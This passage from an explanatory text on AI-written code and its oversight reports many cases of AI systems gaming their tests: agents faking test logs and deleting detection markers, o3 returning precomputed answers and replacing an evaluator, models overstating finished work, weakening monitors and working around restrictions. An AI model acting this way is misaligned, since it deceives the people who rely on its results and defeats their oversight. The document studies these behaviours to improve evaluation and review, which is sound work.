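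Sakana AI had published the kernels, so other people could run them. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user found that the system's code was three times slower than the original. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in Sakana AI's code. He added that the company should have been suspicious when two runs of its benchmark gave "wildly different results".

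Sakana AI thanked the readers who had tested the kernels and admitted that the system had found a way to cheat. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Rerunning the kernels exposed the false speeds, and reading the code helped explain them.

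The company's researchers later looked for other false gains. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an evolutionary system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard set of kernel problems, and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast only because they exploited a loophole. For instance, some tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could exceed them. If every correct output is smaller than the error the evaluator allows, a kernel can pass by returning zeros.

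Lange and colleagues' new benchmark tests each kernel on more varied inputs and starting conditions. They also had language models read kernels before running them and predict whether they would fail. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the models were right 82% of the time about whether a kernel would compile, 80% about its use of memory and 73% about whether its numerical results would be correct. Guessing would give 50%. The predictions are accurate enough to screen out many bad kernels, but they would be a poor way to decide which ones to trust. Lange and colleagues still ran the kernels that passed.

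Reading code works better when the reviewer knows which tricks to look for. In March 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reviewed Sakana AI's published kernels without running them. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel marked correct. If the review classed it as gaming the benchmark or merely calling existing library routines, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

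*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, offers another check, which works out the shortest time in which the hardware could do the calculation. In one example the limit is 0.138 milliseconds, so any kernel that seems to finish sooner must have something wrong with it. The check doesn't require reading the code or running it a second time. It would catch the most extreme false results, but not those that stay within the limit.

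### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025 researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia applied evolutionary search to coding agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads records of its own performance on a set of programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code, leaving the language model unchanged.

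If the new agent works and can still edit code, the system adds it to an archive along with its score. The system then picks another parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have had few offspring. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvements also helped when the agent used different language models.

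The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and used test scores instead. They acknowledge that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, the agents could drift further from what people want with every generation, and their code could become too complicated to understand. This applies the older argument about many rounds of change to a working system.

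Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports two kinds of cheating. Sometimes an agent wrote a fake log that showed its code passing tests the agent had never run. The log then became part of the text the model was working from, so the agent later treated the tests as passed. A person who read only the log would have been fooled too, because a fake log can look just like a real one.

The researchers then asked the system to fix this problem, and scored agents on how rarely they made up tool results. To detect made-up results, the researchers added special markers to the text and told the system not to remove them. Many of the agents' solutions were real improvements. But some agents removed the markers, so the detector found nothing wrong, and one of these agents got a perfect score.

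Rerunning the measurement would have given the same perfect score, because the agent had disabled the measurement. The researchers discovered this by reading the agent's changes in the archive, which recorded every edit. Anyone who knew what the markers were for could see that deleting them was not a solution. Readable code helped here in a way it had not with the CUDA Engineer, but conditions were favorable because the reviewers had designed the detector and had few agents to review.

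Zhang and colleagues suggest giving future systems a part that cannot be changed, which could evaluate the rest of the system and stop it. Lenat similarly kept Eurisko's rules from changing part of its code. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the agents could not change how the system kept its archive or chose parents.

Some later systems can change more of their own parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. A record of its edits would help people work out what happened, but they would have little chance to read a change before the agent used it.

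## Readable code that games its tests, 2024 to 2026

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine select among programs and leave the language model that writes them unchanged. Developers also apply selection to the model itself, through reinforcement learning. After a model has learned to imitate human text and code, they give it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the numbers inside it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the score usually depends on whether the code passes a test suite. For other tasks, it often comes from people's ratings or a second model that predicts what people would approve of.

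Reinforcement partly undoes a protection that imitation provided. A model that only imitates programmers should rarely delete a safety check to make a test pass. But if deleting the check earns a reward, reinforcement makes the model more likely to do it again, just as GenProg's search kept patches that passed the tests by removing features. Satisfying the tests without doing the intended task is called test gaming or reward hacking.

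### Why rewarded code can stay readable

Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from the way it wrote before reinforcement. In an idealised version of this training, the model ends up writing a given program with probability

P_new = P_old · e^(r/β) / Z

where P_old is the probability before reinforcement, r is the program's reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

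Programs that earn the same reward therefore stay in the same proportions to each other as before training. If tidy programs were ten times as common as messy ones among those that pass the tests, they still are after training, although nobody rewarded tidiness. But the same is true of correctness. The faulty `is_leap_year` and a correct version both pass the four tests in the earlier example, so this training would not favour the correct one.

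If honest attempts at a task always fail and one attempt in 100 passes by gaming the tests, a reward of 1 for passing raises gaming to about 2.7% of attempts with β at 1, and to about 99.6% with a weaker penalty, β at 0.1. The same model writes both the gaming programs and the honest ones, so the gaming programs are likely to have the same sensible names and comments.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and developers can only reward what the model happens to try. Readability can also decline if messier programs earn higher rewards.

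### Programs trained to satisfy a hurried checker

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when the reward reflects human approval instead of correctness. They started with a fairly small model trained to imitate correct solutions to programming puzzles. They had too few human ratings to train it further, so they watched how people checked programs and built a substitute reward. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle. This reward matched people's judgements nearly as well as those judgements matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

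Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from the model before and after this training, without knowing which version had written them. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that people accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
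| Average time spent on a program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The first row covers only puzzles that both versions got wrong. Overall, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes with the trained model's programs, although they spent slightly longer on them.

The trained model's wrong programs were also less readable, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. In one pair, the original model put its logic in a short function called `check`, where the students could easily find the error. The trained model wrote nested loops with no helper functions, so the students relied more on their own tests, and the program passed all of them. But it passed only 26.8% of the puzzle's full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

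This is some of the best evidence that readable code helps people find mistakes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of readability. The trained model had also become better at passing simple tests, and that would have fooled people even if its code had stayed tidy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing every test instead, its programs became more correct, and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

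### The price of checkable mathematics

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues looked for a way to make a model more accurate while keeping its work easy to check. They used school mathematics problems, not code. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It solved more problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors when they judged such solutions.

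Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, alongside a small one, the verifier, which used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The verifier learned to score solutions by how likely they were to be correct. The researchers instructed the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" and rewarded it based on whether its solution fit that role and how highly the verifier scored it.

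| Prover's solution | Verifier's score above average | Verifier's score below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and correct, or sneaky and incorrect | Plus the margin above average | −1 |
| Helpful and incorrect, or sneaky and correct | Minus the margin above average | −1 |

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions, so earlier tricks tended to stop working. Hillis's parasites had improved his sorting programs in a similar way.

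By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those of the original model. OpenAI reports that the prover's accuracy improved about half as much as it would have if the prover had been rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and training became unstable with one ten times smaller than usual.

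The method also requires a way to tell which answers are right. In another version, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, and in the early rounds it ended up solving fewer than 20% of its training problems. A programming version would probably use a test suite to decide which solutions are right. If the tests were weak, a "helpful" prover could earn its reward by writing a persuasive but incorrect program.

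Dividing the work between two models may avoid some of the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes training one model to find correct solutions and another to translate them into a form that is easy to check. But a translated program may behave differently from the original, so people would have to run the translated version or show that the two versions do the same thing.

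### Cheating explained in the comments

By 2025, outside evaluators regularly saw models game their tests. One of these evaluators was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they behave. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases involving o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, but its code looked for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timing, so the kernel appeared to take almost no time. The false speed resembled that of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, but o3 described the trick at the top of the function: "if we can see the pre-computed reference tensor we simply return it". In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success, much as one of Eurisko's rules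 had given itself credit by altering the records.

A reviewer would not have needed much skill to reject that kernel, but would have had to open the file. Someone who looked only at the score would have seen a correct answer and extraordinary speed.

METR found test gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually gamed the test in every run. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the model had different tools. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the task its writer considered easiest to game, which was to speed up a training script without changing the model it produced. A program could copy the finished model and skip the training.

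METR noticed the gaming on RE-Bench by looking into unusually high scores. This wouldn't work on HCAST, where many tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so METR had another model read the runs and flag suspicious ones. Both methods raised many false alarms, and people reviewed the flagged runs.

METR also compared the methods on an older model's runs. Both methods found the same two cases, the second model found two more, and the search for high scores found another. If the methods missed cases independently, the estimated total would be about six, including one that neither found. The numbers are too small for a reliable estimate, but METR thought its counts might be much too low.

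The model often seemed to recognise that its solution wasn't what the user wanted. After o3 proposed the kernel trick, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did match.

METR also tried adding instructions to the task of speeding up training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. The institute was formerly called the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

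| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Each instruction was tested in only 20 runs, so the difference between 80% and 95% is three runs. That gives little reason to think that asking for intended methods made things worse, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

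METR knew of only one person who had gamed one of its tasks in a similar way to the models, although people earned more for higher scores. This suggests that the models picked up the habit mainly from reinforcement and not from imitating programmers, though people may also have had fewer chances to cheat in such technical ways.

METR considered the cheating fairly harmless at the time because the models were open about it and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. It warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR therefore preferred to use each discovery to repair the scoring program.

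### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Cheating is hard to count when honest solutions can also pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this by making the tests contradict the task. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, for example by requiring a function to return 3 for inputs where the correct result was 2. In another, they kept the original test and added a conflicting one, so the same call had to return two different results. They told the models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong, so any program that passed had broken the instructions.

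The researchers altered 349 problems from SWE-bench, which involve large existing projects, and 103 contest problems. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed answer.

The models' code often contained comments about what they had done, but these varied in how much they revealed.

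| What the model did | Comment or explanation in the code |
|---|---|
| Reversed the condition in a test | Python treats the two classes as the same object |
| Made an error code count as equal to any text | This was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality" |
| Counted calls and changed the answer on the second one | The code was tracking calls for a named test |

The third comment reveals the cheat. The second accurately describes what the code does, but "flexible equality" makes an absurd feature sound almost reasonable. The class containing it had the ordinary name `ViolationErrorCode`. The first comment gives a technical argument for editing a test that the model had been told not to edit. Here a reviewer could ignore the argument and check whether the test file had changed.

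Zhong and colleagues also used language models as monitors to detect the cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. A coding model's explanation sometimes misled the monitor. In one problem, the task was to stop a database tool from relying on two outdated option names, but the altered test required the tool to prefer the old names over the new ones when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 did what the test required and described this as "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted the explanation because the code supported both sets of names, although preferring the old ones contradicted the task.

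Keeping old names working is a good reason for many real code changes, so the excuse was convincing. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented the excuse to justify cheating or had misunderstood the task. They also didn't test how human reviewers would compare with the monitors.

Some changes to the instructions helped a great deal, as GPT-5's rates show. All three rows use problems with conflicting tests.

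| Change | Gaming rate before | Gaming rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench problems | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person, SWE-bench problems | 54% | 9% |

The option to stop was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost nothing in the models tested, but it also made the models worse at the ordinary problems. Giving them read-only access to the tests avoided most of that loss and stopped them from passing by editing tests, though they could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

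These rates don't show how often models cheat in everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution. But gaming isn't limited to impossible tasks. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models also exploited the scoring on realistic tasks that required them to make existing code faster.

### Test gaming in 2026

Developers now measure how often their own models game tests. The following rates on impossible coding tasks come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and from All Things How, which covers the results for Claude Opus 4.7.

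| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The newer models responded better to instructions not to cheat, but without those instructions Opus 4.7 was no less likely to cheat than Opus 4.6. A user who doesn't forbid cheating would see little of the improvement.

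Several cases that Rogero collected would have been hard to catch by reading the finished program:

- In June, the coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer instead of working one out.
- METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.
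- METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to game about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, using various methods to get the grading rubric from the testing software.

A copied solution to a software problem may be correct, readable and safe to use, but this kind of cheating makes the score a less reliable measure of the model's ability. An auditor therefore has to read the record of how the model got its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on one of METR's main sets of tasks that METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of its abilities.

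The most serious case involved far more than a test file. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months during training, and the company noticed only when the system crashed in early July. Later that month, its models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. Asking for clearer variable names in the final answer would not have prevented this.

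Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero notes that Cursor found they generally do, except among GPT models, while ImpossibleBench found the same except among Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long programming tasks, found that more capable models game them less. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested in July how quickly three models could make a small neural network train, and ranked Claude Fable 5 first both for speed and for gaming the task. The studies use different tasks and count different things as cheating, so their rates can't be compared directly.

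Test gaming may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Rogero reports that when Anthropic let a model learn to game its training tasks, the model became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that gaming was allowed reduced this effect. Nobody fully understands why, and later work found gaps in the method. In September, Anthropic wrote that reducing test gaming during reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour.

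Lower rates of test gaming on a benchmark would be good news, but they wouldn't prove that the problem is gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise when they are being evaluated and because monitoring has limits.

### What the code does and why the model wrote it

Readers can check a model's description of what its code does by reading the code and running it. The model's reason for writing the code that way is harder to check, because the main evidence is what the model wrote while working.

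The comment on o3's kernel accurately described the code, making it clear that it returned an existing answer. There is also some evidence that such explanations matched the models' reasons. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI used an automatic classifier to search o3's written reasoning on 2,752 past queries. METR's staff read the 15 queries that the classifier ranked as most suspicious and found reasoning about gaming, with explanations very similar to those in o3's answers. These were the clearest cases, so the comparison doesn't show how often explanations are faithful.

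METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a more direct test of written reasoning. Researchers gave models clues to the answer and checked whether the models' reasoning revealed that they had used the clues. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning. The result is encouraging for catching complicated tricks, which are hard to carry out without working through the steps, but less so for simple shortcuts that a model can take without writing anything down.

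A model's final answer can also contradict its reasoning. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes an example that Anthropic found while reviewing the training of Claude Opus 4. Asked to prove a theorem, the model worked out in its scratchpad that the task was impossible, then gave what Anthropic called a "superficially reasonable solution". A user who saw only the solution would not have known that the model had found the task impossible.

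A model's written reasoning can reflect how it reached a decision without justifying that decision. Rogero cites a 2026 study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of test-gaming episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. The rationale often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. A reviewer who reads it learns what the model did, but still has to decide whether the user would have wanted it.

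Training models to win approval can make their explanations less useful. Besides their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, using two different models of human judgement to provide the reward. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and people found their invented evidence more convincing. Flint had feared this outcome for a machine trained to explain the planets. This experiment did not test explanations of code, but a developer who rewards pleasing explanations of code creates the same incentive.

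Coding agents also summarise whole sessions, and many users will read the summary before any of the code. Rogero describes a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found high rates of "overselling", or lying about how well a task had gone, and of agents weakening the processes meant to monitor or review them. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

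Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it is less honest than other recent Claude models when instructed to state something it knows to be false, if it considers the harm small. Anthropic also found rare cases during internal use in which the model worked around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

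An agent may also do real work on a different problem from the one it was given. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an outline of METR's report of that name, describes agents that made critical errors on tasks where they couldn't improve a score step by step. The agents found reasons to do easier versions of the tasks and overstated what they had accomplished. Someone who read the agent's summary without comparing the work with the original request might not notice the substitution.

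## When most code goes unread, 2025 and 2026

The comment explaining o3's kernel trick could help only someone who opened the file. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a way of programming without reading the code, which he called "vibe coding". He told a language model what he wanted and accepted everything it wrote. Willison (2025) reproduces the post, in which Karpathy wrote, "I don't read the diffs anymore." A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. When an error message appeared, Karpathy pasted it back to the model without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When the model couldn't fix a bug, he asked for random changes until it went away. This is similar to how GenProg repaired programs, except that GenProg used a test suite to check the changes and Karpathy checked them himself.

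In the same post, which Futurism quotes, Karpathy called vibe coding "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". The following month, he wrote in a reply that Willison also published that he rarely used the method fully and more often still looked at the code. Fowler (2026) advises in *Vibe Coding* that the method be used only for disposable software with a limited audience, because the results often have problems with correctness, security and maintenance.

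By 2026 people were also leaving code unread in software that many others relied on, usually because there was too much to read, not because they had decided that reading was pointless.

### How much code models write

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, a figure LeMagIT covered in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). According to Infobae's October report on the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

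These figures had risen quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) puts Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May, up from low single digits in February 2025, and reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. A jump from eight times to 45 times in one quarter is so large that the two figures may measure different things. A few engineers who each run many agents would greatly raise an average without changing the typical engineer's output.

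Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Bodkin and colleagues also found traces of AI use in 17% of changes to open-source AI projects by mid-2026. The true share is probably higher, since AI use often leaves no trace.

The amount of code can grow faster than the amount of useful work. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. Reviewers still have to deal with all of the code, including any that wasn't worth writing.

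### How much of it people review

In most software teams, a programmer submits each change as a "pull request". A colleague reads it, may comment on it, and approves it before it becomes part of the main version of the program. Records of this process show how often people review code, but not how carefully they read it.

Some of the best records come from a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

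| Share of pull requests | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

About half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment, both before and after the change. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but reviewers seem to have had no spare capacity for closer work and to have handled the extra load with approvals that took less effort.

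This did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden decline, but point out that reverts don't capture faults nobody has noticed or code that has become harder to maintain.

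They also found that people scrutinized AI-authored code. AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is more worrying. It draws on records from 22,000 developers and compares the periods when their teams used AI least and most. In the periods of heaviest use, 31% more pull requests merged without any review, the median review time was five times as long, and the average change was 51% larger. The number of incidents (failures in software already in use) per pull request more than tripled. These are correlations over two years in which much else changed, and Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market. Faros could also be right about incidents among its customers even if He and colleagues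 are right about reverts at their company, because a team can repair the code after an incident without reverting the original change.

On GitHub, Bodkin and colleagues found that people still reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, much as they had in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the data by contributor removed this gap. Only 42 accounts merged 300 or more changes in a quarter, usually with automation, and the review rate for their changes fell from about 50% to below 30%.

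The amount that reviewers wrote changed more. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and 46% on other changes. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or AI reviewers may already have dealt with the obvious problems. Bodkin and colleagues consider the fall only suggestive.

### Attention per line

A simple calculation shows what happens when output grows faster than the time available to read it. Suppose that the number of changes grows by a factor n, the size of each change by s, the number of reviewers by r, and the time each reviewer spends reading by t. The average attention per line is then multiplied by

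(r · t) / (n · s)

At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, a factor of about 1.74. If each reviewer spent as much time reading as before, reading time per line fell to 1.5 / (3.1 × 1.74), or about 28% of what it was. This estimate treats all lines alike and assumes that the average pull request grew in proportion to the median, which may be wrong if a few were enormous.

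Each reviewer then has about 3.6 times as many lines to deal with. Suppose a reviewer used to read 1,000 lines a week in five hours, or 18 seconds per line. The reviewer could respond in several ways.

| Response to 3,600 lines | Hours a week | Share of lines read | Seconds per line read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything faster | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Read some of it as carefully as before | 5 | 28% | 18 |
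| Read everything as carefully as before | 18 | 100% | 18 |

The company did some of the first two. People reviewed 68% of changes instead of 89%, so this reviewer would have about 6.5 seconds for each line in the changes people still reviewed, assuming the skipped changes were the same average size as the rest.

Reviewers may also be spending more of their week reading code. Voss cites a vendor's survey from early 2026 in which the median respondent spent 11.4 hours a week reviewing generated code and 9.8 hours writing new code. But even doubling their reading time would bring attention per line back to only 56% of its earlier level.

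Reviewers could not come close to keeping up with the growth Anthropic reports by working longer hours. If an engineer produced 100 lines a day in 2024 (an invented number) and a colleague read them at 18 seconds each, the review took half an hour. At 45 times the output, it would take 22.5 hours a day. Clear names and a sensible structure might halve the time needed to check a line, but that would make up for only one of the more than five doublings in a 45-fold increase.

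### Does relying on AI weaken the people who check it?

Reviewers with a few seconds per line depend heavily on what they already know. In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial of whether people learn less when AI helps them write code (Shen and Tamkin 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*). Developers worked with Trio, a Python library for handling several tasks at once, which was new to them. One group had an AI assistant, the other coded by hand, and both then took a quiz.

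According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, the 52 participants scored an average of 50% if they had used AI and 67% if they hadn't. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though news reports often called it a 17% drop. Shen and Tamkin found that AI use impaired people's ability to understand concepts, read code and debug, which are the skills a reviewer needs. The AI group didn't save a significant amount of time on average.

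How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about as well as the people who coded by hand, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. However, participants chose how to use it, so those who were keen to learn may have asked more questions and might have done well anyway.

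The trial is good evidence that having a model do the work can keep people from learning what they need to review it. It is much weaker evidence that experienced programmers lose skills they already have, because the participants were junior engineers learning something new and took the quiz soon afterwards. The trial also did not test whether participants would miss more faults in code written by a colleague or a model. A company that hires junior engineers now and expects them to review critical code in five years still has reason to be concerned. Anthropic notes in its account of the trial that people will need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

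### Keeping people reading

One response to the flood of code is to match the depth of review to the damage a mistake could do, as Osmani recommends. A change to a minor setting might get an automatic check and a glance. A change to a payment system should get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check, and review by a person who knows the system.

Osmani also wants agents to submit small changes, each with a statement of its purpose and proof that someone ran it. Agents usually work out reasons for what they do, but these rarely reach the reviewer, so he suggests keeping a log of the options the agent considered and rejected. This would help reviewers compare the code with its purpose, although the reasons an agent gives may not be the ones it acted on. Small changes make each decision easier, but they give reviewers more decisions to make and don't reduce the total number of lines.

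AI reviewers can read all the code. Osmani reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving a substantive review rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its own AI reviewer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a case in which the AI reviewer found an existing fault in code next to the change, where a person skimming the new lines would have been unlikely to look.

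*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post that Osmani co-wrote, describes how Anthropic automates much of the review process for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude tests each change, and a second agent reviews it without seeing the first agent's conversation. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each suspected bug is real. A separate security review can block the change. Finally, an automatic classifier decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one or none, though some parts of the code always require human approval.

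The programmer who writes as paddo objected that every reviewer in this process is Claude. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 30% of bugs of a certain kind. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same bug only about once in 400 cases. If they all miss the same bugs, 30% will still get through, because the other four reviewers will catch nothing that the first one missed.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes 51 reviews from paddo's own projects in which a model from another company checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 of these reviews and a serious one in 29. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

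These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. One large change accounted for 12 of the 29 serious cases, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The comparison also lacks a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The comparison still shows that passing one AI review is weak evidence that a change has no serious faults.

Developers can also try to train models to support oversight. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. A model could sincerely pursue this broad aim and still produce more code than anyone has time to read, even if the code is clear and well explained.

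Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the team to explain it without help from AI. For each question about the design, the code or the process, at least one person on the team would have to be able to answer. Nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work.

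Auditors would examine only a sample, but a sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a team doesn't understand 10% of its contributions, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of including at least one. If the share is 1%, the chance is 18%. Audits would therefore be better at showing that a company had stopped paying attention than at catching a particular dangerous change. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that competition could push companies to weaken the audits, and that auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail it.

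### Judging software by what it does

Another response is to stop reading the code and check how the software behaves instead. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) describes the "software factory", in which nobody writes or reviews the code and automatic checks determine whether it is good enough.

Osmani's example is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone. Chen produces about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. He writes detailed plans, has 20 to 30 agents carry them out, and runs their work through an automated gate before merging it. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for one person with no large team or old system to protect, but would expect trouble if a team with many users copied it.

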